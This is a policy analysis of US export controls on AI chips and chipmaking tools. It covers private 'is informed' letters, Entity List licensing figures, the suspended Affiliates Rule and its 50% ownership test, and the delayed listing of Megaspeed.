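BIS repeated this pattern in 2023. In July, the government informed Nvidia that it needed licenses to send some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and to other regions, including some Middle Eastern countries. In October, BIS published a rule covering exports to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia (2026) described both steps in its quarterly report filed in May 2026.

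In November 2024, the Commerce Department sent a letter to the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC. Reuters reported that the letter restricted exports of advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and that TSMC told those customers it was suspending shipments. A few weeks earlier, a TSMC-made chip had turned up in a Huawei AI processor. The concern was that a customer might be ordering chips for somebody else, but the letter covered a class of chips, not just the suspected customer.

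BIS followed it in January 2025 with a general rule for contract chipmakers. Under the rule, certain advanced chips are presumed to fall under the AI controls unless the manufacturer has grounds to conclude otherwise. In November 2026, BIS allowed fewer ways to overcome that presumption for chip designers in countries where the most powerful chips need a license.

### The H20 and chip-design software

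Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its published limits in 2023. On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The notice also covered other chips with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, and it applied to China, other countries in Group D:5, and companies headquartered in them. The reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the Nvidia filing quoted by TipRanks.

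Nvidia had inventory and purchase commitments for the H20, which it could no longer freely sell, and at first it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that the charge came to $4.5 billion and that it could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20 products that quarter. The controls also covered the MI308 chip from AMD, Nvidia's main US rival, according to Fortune (2025).

In its May 2026 filing, Nvidia still traces the H20 requirement to that April notice. The government began granting licenses in August 2025. Officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they never published a regulation requiring this. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that in January 2026, BIS published a policy of reviewing applications case by case for chips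 up to the level of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than the H20. Nine months after the notice, outsiders could then see how BIS would review this class of chip.

The letters about chip-design software were in force for less time. In May 2025, BIS told Cadence, Synopsys and the German company Siemens that they needed licenses to supply such software to China. It withdrew the requirement about six weeks later, in early July, while the US and China were carrying out a trade deal. The risk of military use in China can hardly have changed much in that time, so the withdrawal suggests that the government was also using the letters as leverage in the trade dispute. Letters are easier to use this way because they require no published findings.

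### Speed, secrecy and precision

The clearest advantage of a letter is speed, because BIS can impose a restriction without drafting a rule or waiting for a committee to vote. A listing can also take effect as soon as BIS issues it, so a letter saves only the time before that point. In 2022, BIS used a letter to stop Nvidia's sales while officials were still preparing the general rule.

A letter also lets BIS limit a restriction to certain goods or a single building. BIS named two Hua Hong plants, so the letters could leave sales to the group's other plants unrestricted. BIS can also limit an Entity List entry to specific items and addresses, but changing an entry requires a unanimous committee vote and a new rule, whereas BIS withdrew the software letters within weeks.

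The secrecy is much less reliable, at least for important customers. The SMIC letter was circulating online the day after BIS wrote it. Reuters reported the Hua Hong letters the week after BIS sent them. Nvidia told investors about its notices because they threatened a lot of revenue. BIS can't expect a letter to several large public companies about one of their biggest customers to stay private for long.

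Secrecy may work better for a small front company whose order matters little to the supplier. The supplier would have nothing to tell its investors, and the front company might not learn why the sale fell through. Private naming would be most useful in such cases, which are also the least likely to become public.

### Rivals without a letter

Companies that receive letters complain that their competitors may not have received them. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* reported this objection from Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, in October 2023. Fischer said that BIS was sending more letters, often about products not on its control list, as it tried to get ahead of emerging technologies. A year earlier, Lowenstein Sandler had described the letters as rare. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies,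 also objected to the 2022 letters because they forced some members to stop sales before the general rule came out.

The objection is strongest when a letter restricts a product that the published rules allow. If BIS restricts one company's chip, a competitor with a similar chip can legally take over the sales until it gets its own letter. Chinese customers still get the computing power, and the first company loses the business. BIS can reduce the problem by writing to all the main suppliers at about the same time, as it apparently did with the toolmakers and the software companies. This is practical in an industry with three large suppliers but would be much harder in one with hundreds of distributors.

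Letters about customers leave competitors less room to make the sales that the letters stop, because the general prohibitions still apply to everyone. A toolmaker that received no letter about Hua Hong could still read about its suspected advanced production in the news, and would then have a red flag to resolve. But a news report based on unnamed sources doesn't bind the toolmaker as a letter would.

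Overseas subsidiaries are another gap. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the Hua Hong letters but argued that they would have no effect unless they covered shipments from the toolmakers' foreign subsidiaries. Applied Materials' shift to South Korea after the SMIC letter supports his concern. The Entity List's footnotes extend US controls to more foreign-made goods when the buyer is a particular listed company, but BIS cannot apply them to a plant it has named only in a letter.

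BIS has partly dealt with this through § 744.6, which requires a US person to get a license to ship goods to an advanced chip plant in China, even if the goods are not subject to the EAR. But the rule exempts individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, and a subsidiary incorporated abroad is generally not a US person. Other foreign rules may cover some of such a subsidiary's exports. Whether the Hua Hong letters applied to the subsidiaries depends on wording that BIS has not released.

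People outside the companies can't check such details. *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described an immediate ban on selling equipment to "several" Hua Hong facilities. But the Reuters report it cites described restrictions on certain tools for two facilities. The Commerce Department declined to comment, so a supplier without a letter had no official text to consult.

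### When only the letter was clear

In 2026, a private letter was clearer than the public rules. The license requirement for AI chips sent to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries dates from November 2023. In January 2025, BIS moved part of it into a section of the EAR that it was rewriting for the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule.

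The National Law Review's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes the resulting confusion, in which some companies may have concluded that they could now supply a Chinese group's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS published guidance stating that the older requirement had remained in force.

An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had clearly imposed the requirement on it in a letter. *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports the statement but does not identify the letter. BIS's public announcement about the AI Diffusion Rule had not released Nvidia from an obligation BIS had imposed on it individually.

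Yet the exports apparently continued. One industry source estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips under the supposed loophole in about a year. If that estimate and Nvidia's account are both right, the chips probably reached the Chinese subsidiaries through other sellers, such as server makers that buy from Nvidia. A letter to Nvidia does not bind those companies, and Nvidia notes in its filing that it has no physical control over its products after it sells them. BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, eighteen months after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

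## Does listing a company cut it off?

A listing ends many of a company's direct relationships with US suppliers. It is less certain to stop the company from getting US technology, because the company can buy from suppliers in other countries or order through firms that BIS hasn't named. For several years, BIS also licensed a good deal of trade with the biggest listed companies.

### What happens to US suppliers

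Published trade statistics record goods and countries, not individual buyers, so they are a poor way to measure the effect of a listing. Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues, for example, matched US export controls to detailed customs codes and compared changes in US exports to China with changes in exports to other countries between 2017 and 2021. That design can test a control on a product, but not the effect of listing one company.

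*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, instead tracks relationships between individual firms. It covers 732 Chinese entities that BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. Of these, 92 appeared in a commercial database that uses company filings, websites and press reports to record who supplies whom. The database recorded 358 suppliers for them in all.

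The researchers compared US suppliers of the listed firms with US companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to listed firms. They followed each group from three years before a listing to three years after. The two groups' dealings with Chinese customers had followed similar trends before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later difference.

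As the policy intends, the affected suppliers ended more relationships with Chinese customers. But they also pulled back from customers that BIS had not listed, ending 50% to 75% more of those relationships and taking on 60% to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. The underlying numbers are small, since an affected supplier ended about one relationship with an unlisted Chinese customer every two years. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next. A listing can therefore hurt companies that the government has not accused of anything.

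The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in friendly countries within three years. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison group, while their investment did not change significantly. In the 20 days after a listing, their share prices fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value as a result, and all 156 suppliers in this part of the study lost about $130 billion in total.

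The researchers calculated the $130 billion by multiplying the average loss in market value by the number of suppliers. It includes whatever investors feared about later controls, so it is not a measure of lost sales. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, reports the same immediate fall in share prices, and lower returns for mutual funds that held the shares. This is not independent confirmation, because largely the same team studied the same policy.

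### What the listed company does next

Crosignani and colleagues also found that listed Chinese firms lost more US suppliers than comparable unlisted firms did, and formed more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Revenue rose after the listing at non-US companies that already supplied them, especially those in countries allied with the United States. The researchers give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines that print patterns onto chips. Listed Chinese firms bought more of its machines for several years before the Dutch government restricted the sales.

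A count of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of the replacements. A Chinese toolmaker counts as one supplier even if its machines are slower or less precise than the American ones they replace. The database also covers only about one in eight of the named entities, probably the larger ones, since small buyers seldom appear in their suppliers' filings. If a US company stopped selling to a listed firm directly but its goods still reached the firm through a distributor, the database would show only that the relationship had ended. The study is therefore good evidence that disclosed trade stops, but not that the goods stop arriving.

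The evidence that listings caused the changes is also weaker on the Chinese side. BIS chooses companies partly because they matter to China's technology plans, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to help such companies find domestic suppliers. Some might have switched without a listing, though more slowly. Research on innovation has the same problem. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei as evidence that US export controls unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on US technology. But China was pursuing an industrial policy with the same aim in those years.

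### Trade that continued under license

A supplier can still apply for a license to sell to a customer on the Entity List. In October 2021, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the first detailed figures on how often BIS approved these applications. The figures came from BIS and covered Huawei and SMIC for a little over five months. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) gives the totals, and Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* adds the number of Huawei applications. The table below compares these figures with those BIS has published since.

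| Period | Listed customers | Licenses approved | Approved value |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to April 2021 | Huawei | 113 of 169 applications | Over $61 billion |
| November 2020 to April 2021 | SMIC | 188, about 90% of applications | Over $41 billion |
| 2018 to 2023 | All listed parties in China | 2,641 of 3,934 applications | About $335 billion |
| April to December 2025 | All listed companies | 16; applications not published | Not published |

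The average Huawei license in the first row was worth more than $500 million, so a few approvals could cover a lot of trade. In a 2023 letter, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited the $61 billion as a sign that controls on Huawei needed to be much stronger. BIS had objected to the figures when they came out, calling them "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that could mislead industry, according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021).

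BIS later published six years of data in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024). It approved 67% of the applications involving a listed party in China, but only about 38% by value. The applications it denied, revoked or returned were worth $545 billion. The number of applications rose from 5 in 2018 to 1,751 in 2021, mainly because BIS had added Huawei and SMIC to the list.

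The $335 billion is the total value of licenses, not actual exports. Companies estimate a license's value when they apply, a license generally lasts four years, and many companies never use the full amount. The total also includes foreign-made goods that needed no US license until BIS extended its foreign direct product rule for Huawei in August 2020. Some of these goods were harmless, such as office furniture and exercise equipment. Others were never going to Huawei. For instance, a US company might need a license to sell test equipment to a foreign manufacturer that would use it to make something for Huawei.

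The approval rate is also misleading because BIS publishes its review policy for each listed party, so exporters mostly apply when they expect to succeed. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports the same explanation from export control lawyers. Sales that a presumption of denial deterred exporters from applying for don't appear in the data. Huawei and SMIC were also unusual because BIS reviewed many applications to supply them case by case, whereas most listed parties faced a presumption of denial.

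BIS now appears to have almost stopped granting these licenses. In its *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses (about 44 a month) for companies on the Entity List, mostly for SMIC and Huawei. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, or fewer than two a month, and only for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

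BIS used this comparison to criticize the previous administration, and it did not publish how many applications it received or refused in 2025. Licenses it had already granted may also still be in use. One approved in 2023, for example, would normally last until 2027 unless BIS revoked it.

Congress should now get better data, because a law President Trump signed in August 2025 requires an annual report on license applications for recipients that are on the Entity List or Military End-User List and in an arms-embargoed country such as China. Export Compliance Daily (2025) says each report must name the applicant and the recipient and give the item, its value and BIS's decision. The first report was due in August 2026.

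### Checking where the goods went

One way BIS can find out whether unlicensed goods are reaching listed companies is the end-use check. BIS reported 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. Only 54 took place before shipment, when a bad result could still stop a delivery. BIS did not report how many checks found a problem.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, the Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that BIS's license approval process adequately reduced the risk of wrongly approving exports that might help China's military. But the inspector general also found that BIS had not minimized the risk that controlled technology and software would reach China without authorization. Reviewing license applications does little to prevent unauthorized exports by sellers who never apply.

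When BIS detects such a sale, it can impose penalties. Its administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from the Cadence settlement. The increase is therefore weak evidence that BIS is catching a larger share of violations.

### What it takes to enforce a listing: Applied Materials

The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials in February 2026 involved one product line and one customer, SMIC. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 tools from the company for about $1.4 billion. Most needed no license at the time, because they fell into categories that US companies could ordinarily ship to China. After the "is informed" letter of September 2020 and the listing that December, the same tools needed a license if they were going to SMIC.

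BIS's order describes strong pressure on Applied Materials to keep selling to SMIC. The company estimated that it would lose $112 million to $150 million a year without SMIC's orders for ion implanters, and more than $1 billion without any of SMIC's business. It applied to BIS for licenses and waited. In January 2021, a manager warned that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately.

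The company had been discussing moving some production to South Korea since the spring of 2020, before it received the letter, because it expected restrictions on certain customers. After the letter, it expanded its Korean facility to finish the machines its Massachusetts plant had begun for SMIC. All other customers still got their ion implanters from Massachusetts.

Applied Materials' compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block if a shipment passed a checklist. The checklist tested whether the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment, a standard that comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR.

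Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company sent SMIC equipment for 54 ion implanters in this way. BIS also charged it with two attempted shipments and valued all 56 at about $126 million. To show that these were violations, BIS had to trace the production and the parts. It concluded that the equipment was still American because the work had started in Massachusetts and nearly all the parts had been shipped from there.

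The company must also carry out two internal audits of its exports of chip-making equipment to China and report the results to BIS in 2027 and 2028. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can activate the suspended ban on its exports. The penalty was the legal maximum, but it was only about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion.

BIS mentions in the order that Applied Materials also kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List. None of the 56 charges concerns those shipments.

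### How a listed company can keep buying

The simplest way around a listing is to use a subsidiary that BIS hasn't named. BIS has traditionally applied a listing to the company and to any branch in the same country that is not legally distinct from it. A separately incorporated subsidiary is legally distinct, so a supplier can sell to it on ordinary terms. The supplier needs a license if the listed parent is a party to the sale, for example because the subsidiary is only buying on the parent's behalf. But an outsider may find it hard to tell which company in a corporate group will end up using a server.

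This lasted about two years for Inspur, a Chinese group that makes servers. BIS listed the parent in 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. Until then, a supplier could treat each of the six as an unlisted customer. The most powerful AI chips already needed a license for anyone in China, but Nvidia's H20 chip did not need one until April 2025. In principle, one of these subsidiaries could therefore have bought H20s without a license until it was listed, provided that the supplier did not know of a forbidden use.

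A **successor firm** is harder to deal with because it need not belong to the listed company. Experienced managers can take their knowledge and business contacts to a new company, which starts out unlisted. BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in 2019. Former Sugon executives founded another server company, Nettrix, which BIS listed in March 2025, nearly six years after Sugon.

Listings may also make the next target harder to find. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study based on a database of large AI computing systems, Chinese announcements of new supercomputers often led to US sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The researchers think US restrictions may have encouraged more secrecy, although they were able to add more Chinese systems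 to their database again in 2024.

A listed company can buy servers through a **reseller**. A distributor in a third country orders them from the manufacturer, apparently for its own market, then sells them to the listed company. The resale is illegal without a license, but the manufacturer may not know about it. Prosecutors alleged a more deliberate scheme in March 2026, when they charged three people, including a co-founder of the US server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through intermediary companies in Southeast Asia. The case concerns exports to China in general, but a listed company could use the same route.

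A **shell company** is an intermediary with little or no business of its own. Someone registers it in a convenient country, finds a local person to act as its owner, gives it an address and places the order. When the goods arrive, the company forwards them and may then be abandoned. The Singapore buyer described earlier was a shell company. Renting computing power can achieve the same end without shipping any goods.

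A listed company can replace a shell company by registering another one, but BIS has to discover the new company and take it through the whole listing process. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had frequently issued further rules to add affiliates of listed companies, and that the companies could respond by creating new ones. It proposed to stop relying on names alone.

### The Affiliates Rule and the 50% calculation

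BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, even if BIS had not named the company. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury Department, which applies the same test to companies owned by people whose property it has frozen.

The shares of different listed owners count together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of the same firm:

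30% + 20% = 50%

The firm is therefore subject to the restrictions, even though neither owner has a majority. If the smaller share were 19%, the total would be 49% and the firm would fall outside the rule. If the two owners are subject to different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to the firm. For example, if BIS applied a presumption of denial to the 20% owner but reviewed applications for the 30% owner case by case, the presumption of denial would apply to the firm.

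The restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. If the firm in this example owns half of a second firm, the second firm is restricted too, because a restricted company owns 50% of it. But the listed companies' economic share in the second firm is only 25%, or half of 50%.

In another arrangement, a much larger share can escape. The law firm Davis Polk describes a listed company, A, that owns 49% of company B and 40% of company C. Company B owns the other 60% of C. The economic share of A in C is its direct holding plus its part of B's holding:

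40% + (49% × 60%) = 69.4%

Under the Treasury's method, B's holding in C doesn't count, because A owns less than half of B. That leaves only A's direct 40%, so C is not covered. Davis Polk expects BIS to use the same method, though BIS has not said so explicitly. A well-advised company could arrange its holdings so that they aren't covered.

The rule also depends on ownership, not control. A listed company could appoint another firm's directors, and the rule still wouldn't cover that firm if the listed company held less than half of its shares. The rule also wouldn't cover a successor firm founded by former executives, unless listed parties owned at least 50% of it. BIS treats a significant minority holding or shared board members as a red flag, which leaves the seller to judge how much it matters.

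### What the exporter has to find out

Under the Affiliates Rule, the government still decides which owners are risky, but the exporter has to work out which unnamed companies they own. BIS acknowledged that the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined list of restricted parties, would no longer include every foreign company subject to Entity List requirements.

BIS said that exporters would have an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties to a sale. It also said it could hold them strictly liable, which means that an exporter could break the rule without knowing that its buyer was covered, even if it had inquired in good faith and received a false share register. This is stricter than the knowledge standard that applies to sales to ordinary customers.

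The rule also added a new warning sign to BIS's guidance, known as Red Flag 29. It applies when an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign company but can't determine how much. The exporter must then do one of the following before shipping:

- find out enough to resolve the doubt;
- apply to BIS for a license;
- identify a license exception that covers the sale.

An exporter that applies for a license has to name the listed owners, describe the inquiries it made and explain why they did not establish the ownership percentage. If BIS finds that the listed owners' combined share is below 50%, it returns the application because no license is necessary. It may then publish its finding for other exporters. In such a case the government decides the ownership question instead of the exporter, but only after an exporter has applied.

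Exporters' ability to meet this duty depends on records they don't control. Commercial screening services sell ownership data, but Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, points out that none has complete information. The firm asks whether BIS would penalize a company that used such a service and received no warning. If it would, the firm doubts that full compliance is possible.

BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 200 license applications a year, compared with roughly 30,500 processed in 2025. It evidently expected exporters to settle most ownership questions themselves or give up the sale. A company wrongly caught by the rule could ask to be excluded from its owner's entry, and BIS expected about 35 such requests a year from affiliates of companies on the Entity List and the Military End-User List.

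### A suspended rule

The Affiliates Rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it on November 10, 2025. The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, as Mondaq explains. It was due to last one year. In November 2026, after the two governments extended the truce, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

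The suspension did not reflect any drop in the risk that subsidiaries pose. National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool that the US government could bring back or suspend again at short notice. Exporters therefore have to decide whether to pay for ownership checks that the law may never require. For now, a company like one of Inspur's subsidiaries is again an unlisted customer until BIS names it.

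Lawyers disagree about exactly what the suspension covers. Crowell & Moring advise in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the duty under Red Flag 29 still applies. But the original suspension notice in the Federal Register also suspended the changes to Part 732 of the EAR, where BIS had added Red Flag 29. On that reading, the specific duty is suspended too, though an exporter that knows a listed company owns part of its buyer would still have to follow BIS's older guidance on red flags.

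## How quickly does the government act on what it knows?

With the Affiliates Rule on hold, a subsidiary or front company can buy as an ordinary customer until BIS publishes its name. First, officials have to suspect the company, the End-User Review Committee has to vote to list it, and BIS has to issue a rule. Outsiders can usually date only the rule, because the government keeps its investigations and the committee's votes secret. In 2026, leaks and a scandal at Nvidia revealed when some of the earlier steps happened for a few companies. Much of the delay for those companies came after officials already had a case for listing them.

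### Thirteen months without a new name

BIS added companies to the Entity List regularly for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* counts 80 additions in March, including the six Inspur subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 more in September. After the October rule took effect on October 8, BIS added no more companies until November 23, 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six linked firms.

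During this time, BIS stopped only public additions to the list. It still removed Arrow's Chinese unit in November 2025. The Federal Register gives the effective date as November 10, the same day BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. BIS also wrote privately to Hua Hong's suppliers in April 2026.

### Approved but not published

Part of the delay comes after the committee approves a listing. *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a June Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the committee approved DeepSeek, CXMT and other companies for listing in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not publish the names. The government was also holding off on listing more than 100 other companies that it had flagged as security risks.

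These companies had not all reached the same stage. One source said at least 75 Chinese entities in chipmaking, chipmaking equipment and AI had gone through the committee. Others were slated for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Another source said officials had identified dozens of companies selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and had selected makers of military drones and robot dogs as potential targets. The committee may not have voted on all of these.

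The US government regarded DeepSeek as a clear risk. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced US chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The Defense Department had already designated CXMT a Chinese military company under the Biden administration.

The committee normally has 30 days to vote on a proposal. When BIS listed Megaspeed, at least ten months had passed since the committee voted on DeepSeek and CXMT, but BIS did not list either of them.

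When Reuters asked why it had stopped publishing additions to the Entity List, BIS did not answer directly, and it would not comment on DeepSeek or CXMT. It said it used the list and its other tools every day against "bad actors", which is hard to reconcile with adding no one to the list for eight months.

### Trade talks as a reason to wait

Several of Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 because he feared escalating tensions with China. BIS has not publicly defended such a policy, but there is a reasonable argument for it. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that US defense, car and chip companies need, and it had suspended its export restrictions on them as part of the trade truce. A listing affects one company, which may find another way to buy, whereas China could hurt many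 American manufacturers if it responded by cutting off rare earths. BIS could also still act against the most urgent targets by letter.

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the gap was already the longest in more than a decade. He compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, a game in which the player has to keep hitting, and said the gap was probably letting adversaries obtain American technology. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said that trade policy was overshadowing "a critical national security tool".

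One of Reuters' sources said that listings matter most for companies that suppliers have never heard of, which seems to me the most damaging point. An American supplier that gets an order from DeepSeek already has reason to be careful, and the best AI chips need a license for China anyway. But an obscure company that buys parts for Russian drones may look like any other customer. Sellers would have learned more from the obscure names than from DeepSeek's, and publishing them would presumably have annoyed China less.

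The truce also doesn't obviously explain why BIS stopped listing companies in other countries. Ten of the 29 entries in the October 2025 rule were for Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, according to BIS.

### Megaspeed, from investigation to listing

Megaspeed's case is unusual because the Commerce and Justice departments published some of the dates in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. Other dates come from press reports and sworn testimony, though several of those dates rely on unnamed sources.

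Megaspeed was once part of a Chinese gaming company. In November 2023, a British Virgin Islands company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, sold Megaspeed to its current Singapore owner. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as an official cloud partner, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales*.

In 2024, Commerce opened its investigation after its monitoring detected signs that chips might have been diverted. Megaspeed was growing fast, and by the second half of the year it had imported about $2 billion of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia.

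In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Megaspeed's purchases had jumped in the six weeks before May 15, when the AI Diffusion Rule was due to impose new limits on Megaspeed's region. The government announced on May 13 that it would not enforce the rule.

In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singapore police conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, described in the statement as its chief executive. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

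In **August 2025**, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS investigators to ask about the case, saying Kessler had authorized him to do so. The investigators declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to follow the rules. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, reports that the exchange raised fears inside the department that the case could be compromised. There is no evidence that Kessler ordered anyone to change a finding, and no proof that Nvidia's contact with the investigators caused what followed.

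BIS staff were also told to send any request involving Nvidia through Kessler and not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. People familiar with the matter called these restrictions highly unusual, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*.

In fall 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his advisers refused to act against Megaspeed despite pressure from White House and intelligence officials, according to Axios' sources cited in Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed*. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick on October 13 to ask for an investigation, apparently unaware that one had been open since 2024. Late in the year, the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the case.

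In November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records. Nvidia had supposedly stopped selling to it five months earlier.

**November 2026.** The case became a national scandal. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. BIS added it ten days later.

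Six of the seven listed firms are Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and four other Megaspeed companies. The seventh is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which disputes the listing. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* says that Apex had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS said it listed the firms because of a "significant risk" that they could divert advanced computing products to unauthorized users, so it did not have to show that they had already done so. The rule gave suppliers a 30-day grace period for goods in transit, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

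Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that inspections by BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence that it had illegally transferred chips, and that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. It has hired a US law firm to review its compliance and inventory its processors. The government had not charged Megaspeed by the time of the listing.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation opens, 2024 | Request for Nvidia's records, May 2025 | At least four months |
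| Request for records | Nvidia's "no sell" decision, June 2025 | About one month |
| Nvidia's decision | Listing, November 23, 2026 | About 17 months |
| Bessent's public complaint, November 13, 2026 | Listing | Ten days |

The last row suggests that BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier. BIS may have learned something new about the company's chips in those ten days, but there is no public evidence that it did. The obvious change was that Commerce now had to defend the delay in public.

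### Who was holding up the listing?

Bessent blamed Commerce, saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favored a listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Shepardson and Chiacu, *Bessent blames Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*).

This does not show that the committee had voted. Of the four, only State and Defense always have a vote on it. Commerce, as chair and publisher, could have delayed the case before or after a vote.

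Axios' sources said Lutnick feared escalating the trade war. According to one report, Bessent confronted him about Megaspeed in the White House Situation Room, but a Commerce spokesperson said the conversation never took place. The joint statement praises Lutnick's leadership and cites 17 people charged in six other chip-smuggling investigations. It does not explain why BIS had not listed Megaspeed, an omission that RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) calls a "rather large hole".

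The criminal investigation might have been a better reason to wait. Prosecutors often don't want another agency to alert a suspect or disclose part of the evidence. But Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion, because US agents had come to its offices and questioned its chief executive in June 2025. A listing also needs only a brief stated reason, so BIS could probably have listed the company without revealing much.

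The effect of the delay is uncertain. In November 2026, Bloomberg found that a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang had installed a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which nobody may ship to China without a license. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte traced the equipment to its shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte would not say whether that customer was Megaspeed. If the customer was one of the seven firms, a listing in the summer of 2025 would have required Gigabyte to get a license before shipping.

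### Did Nvidia act before the government?

Judging by the dates alone, Nvidia decided Megaspeed was too risky 17 months before BIS did. That would be a reason to leave the judgment to sellers, who deal with the customer directly and can turn down an order without a committee's approval.

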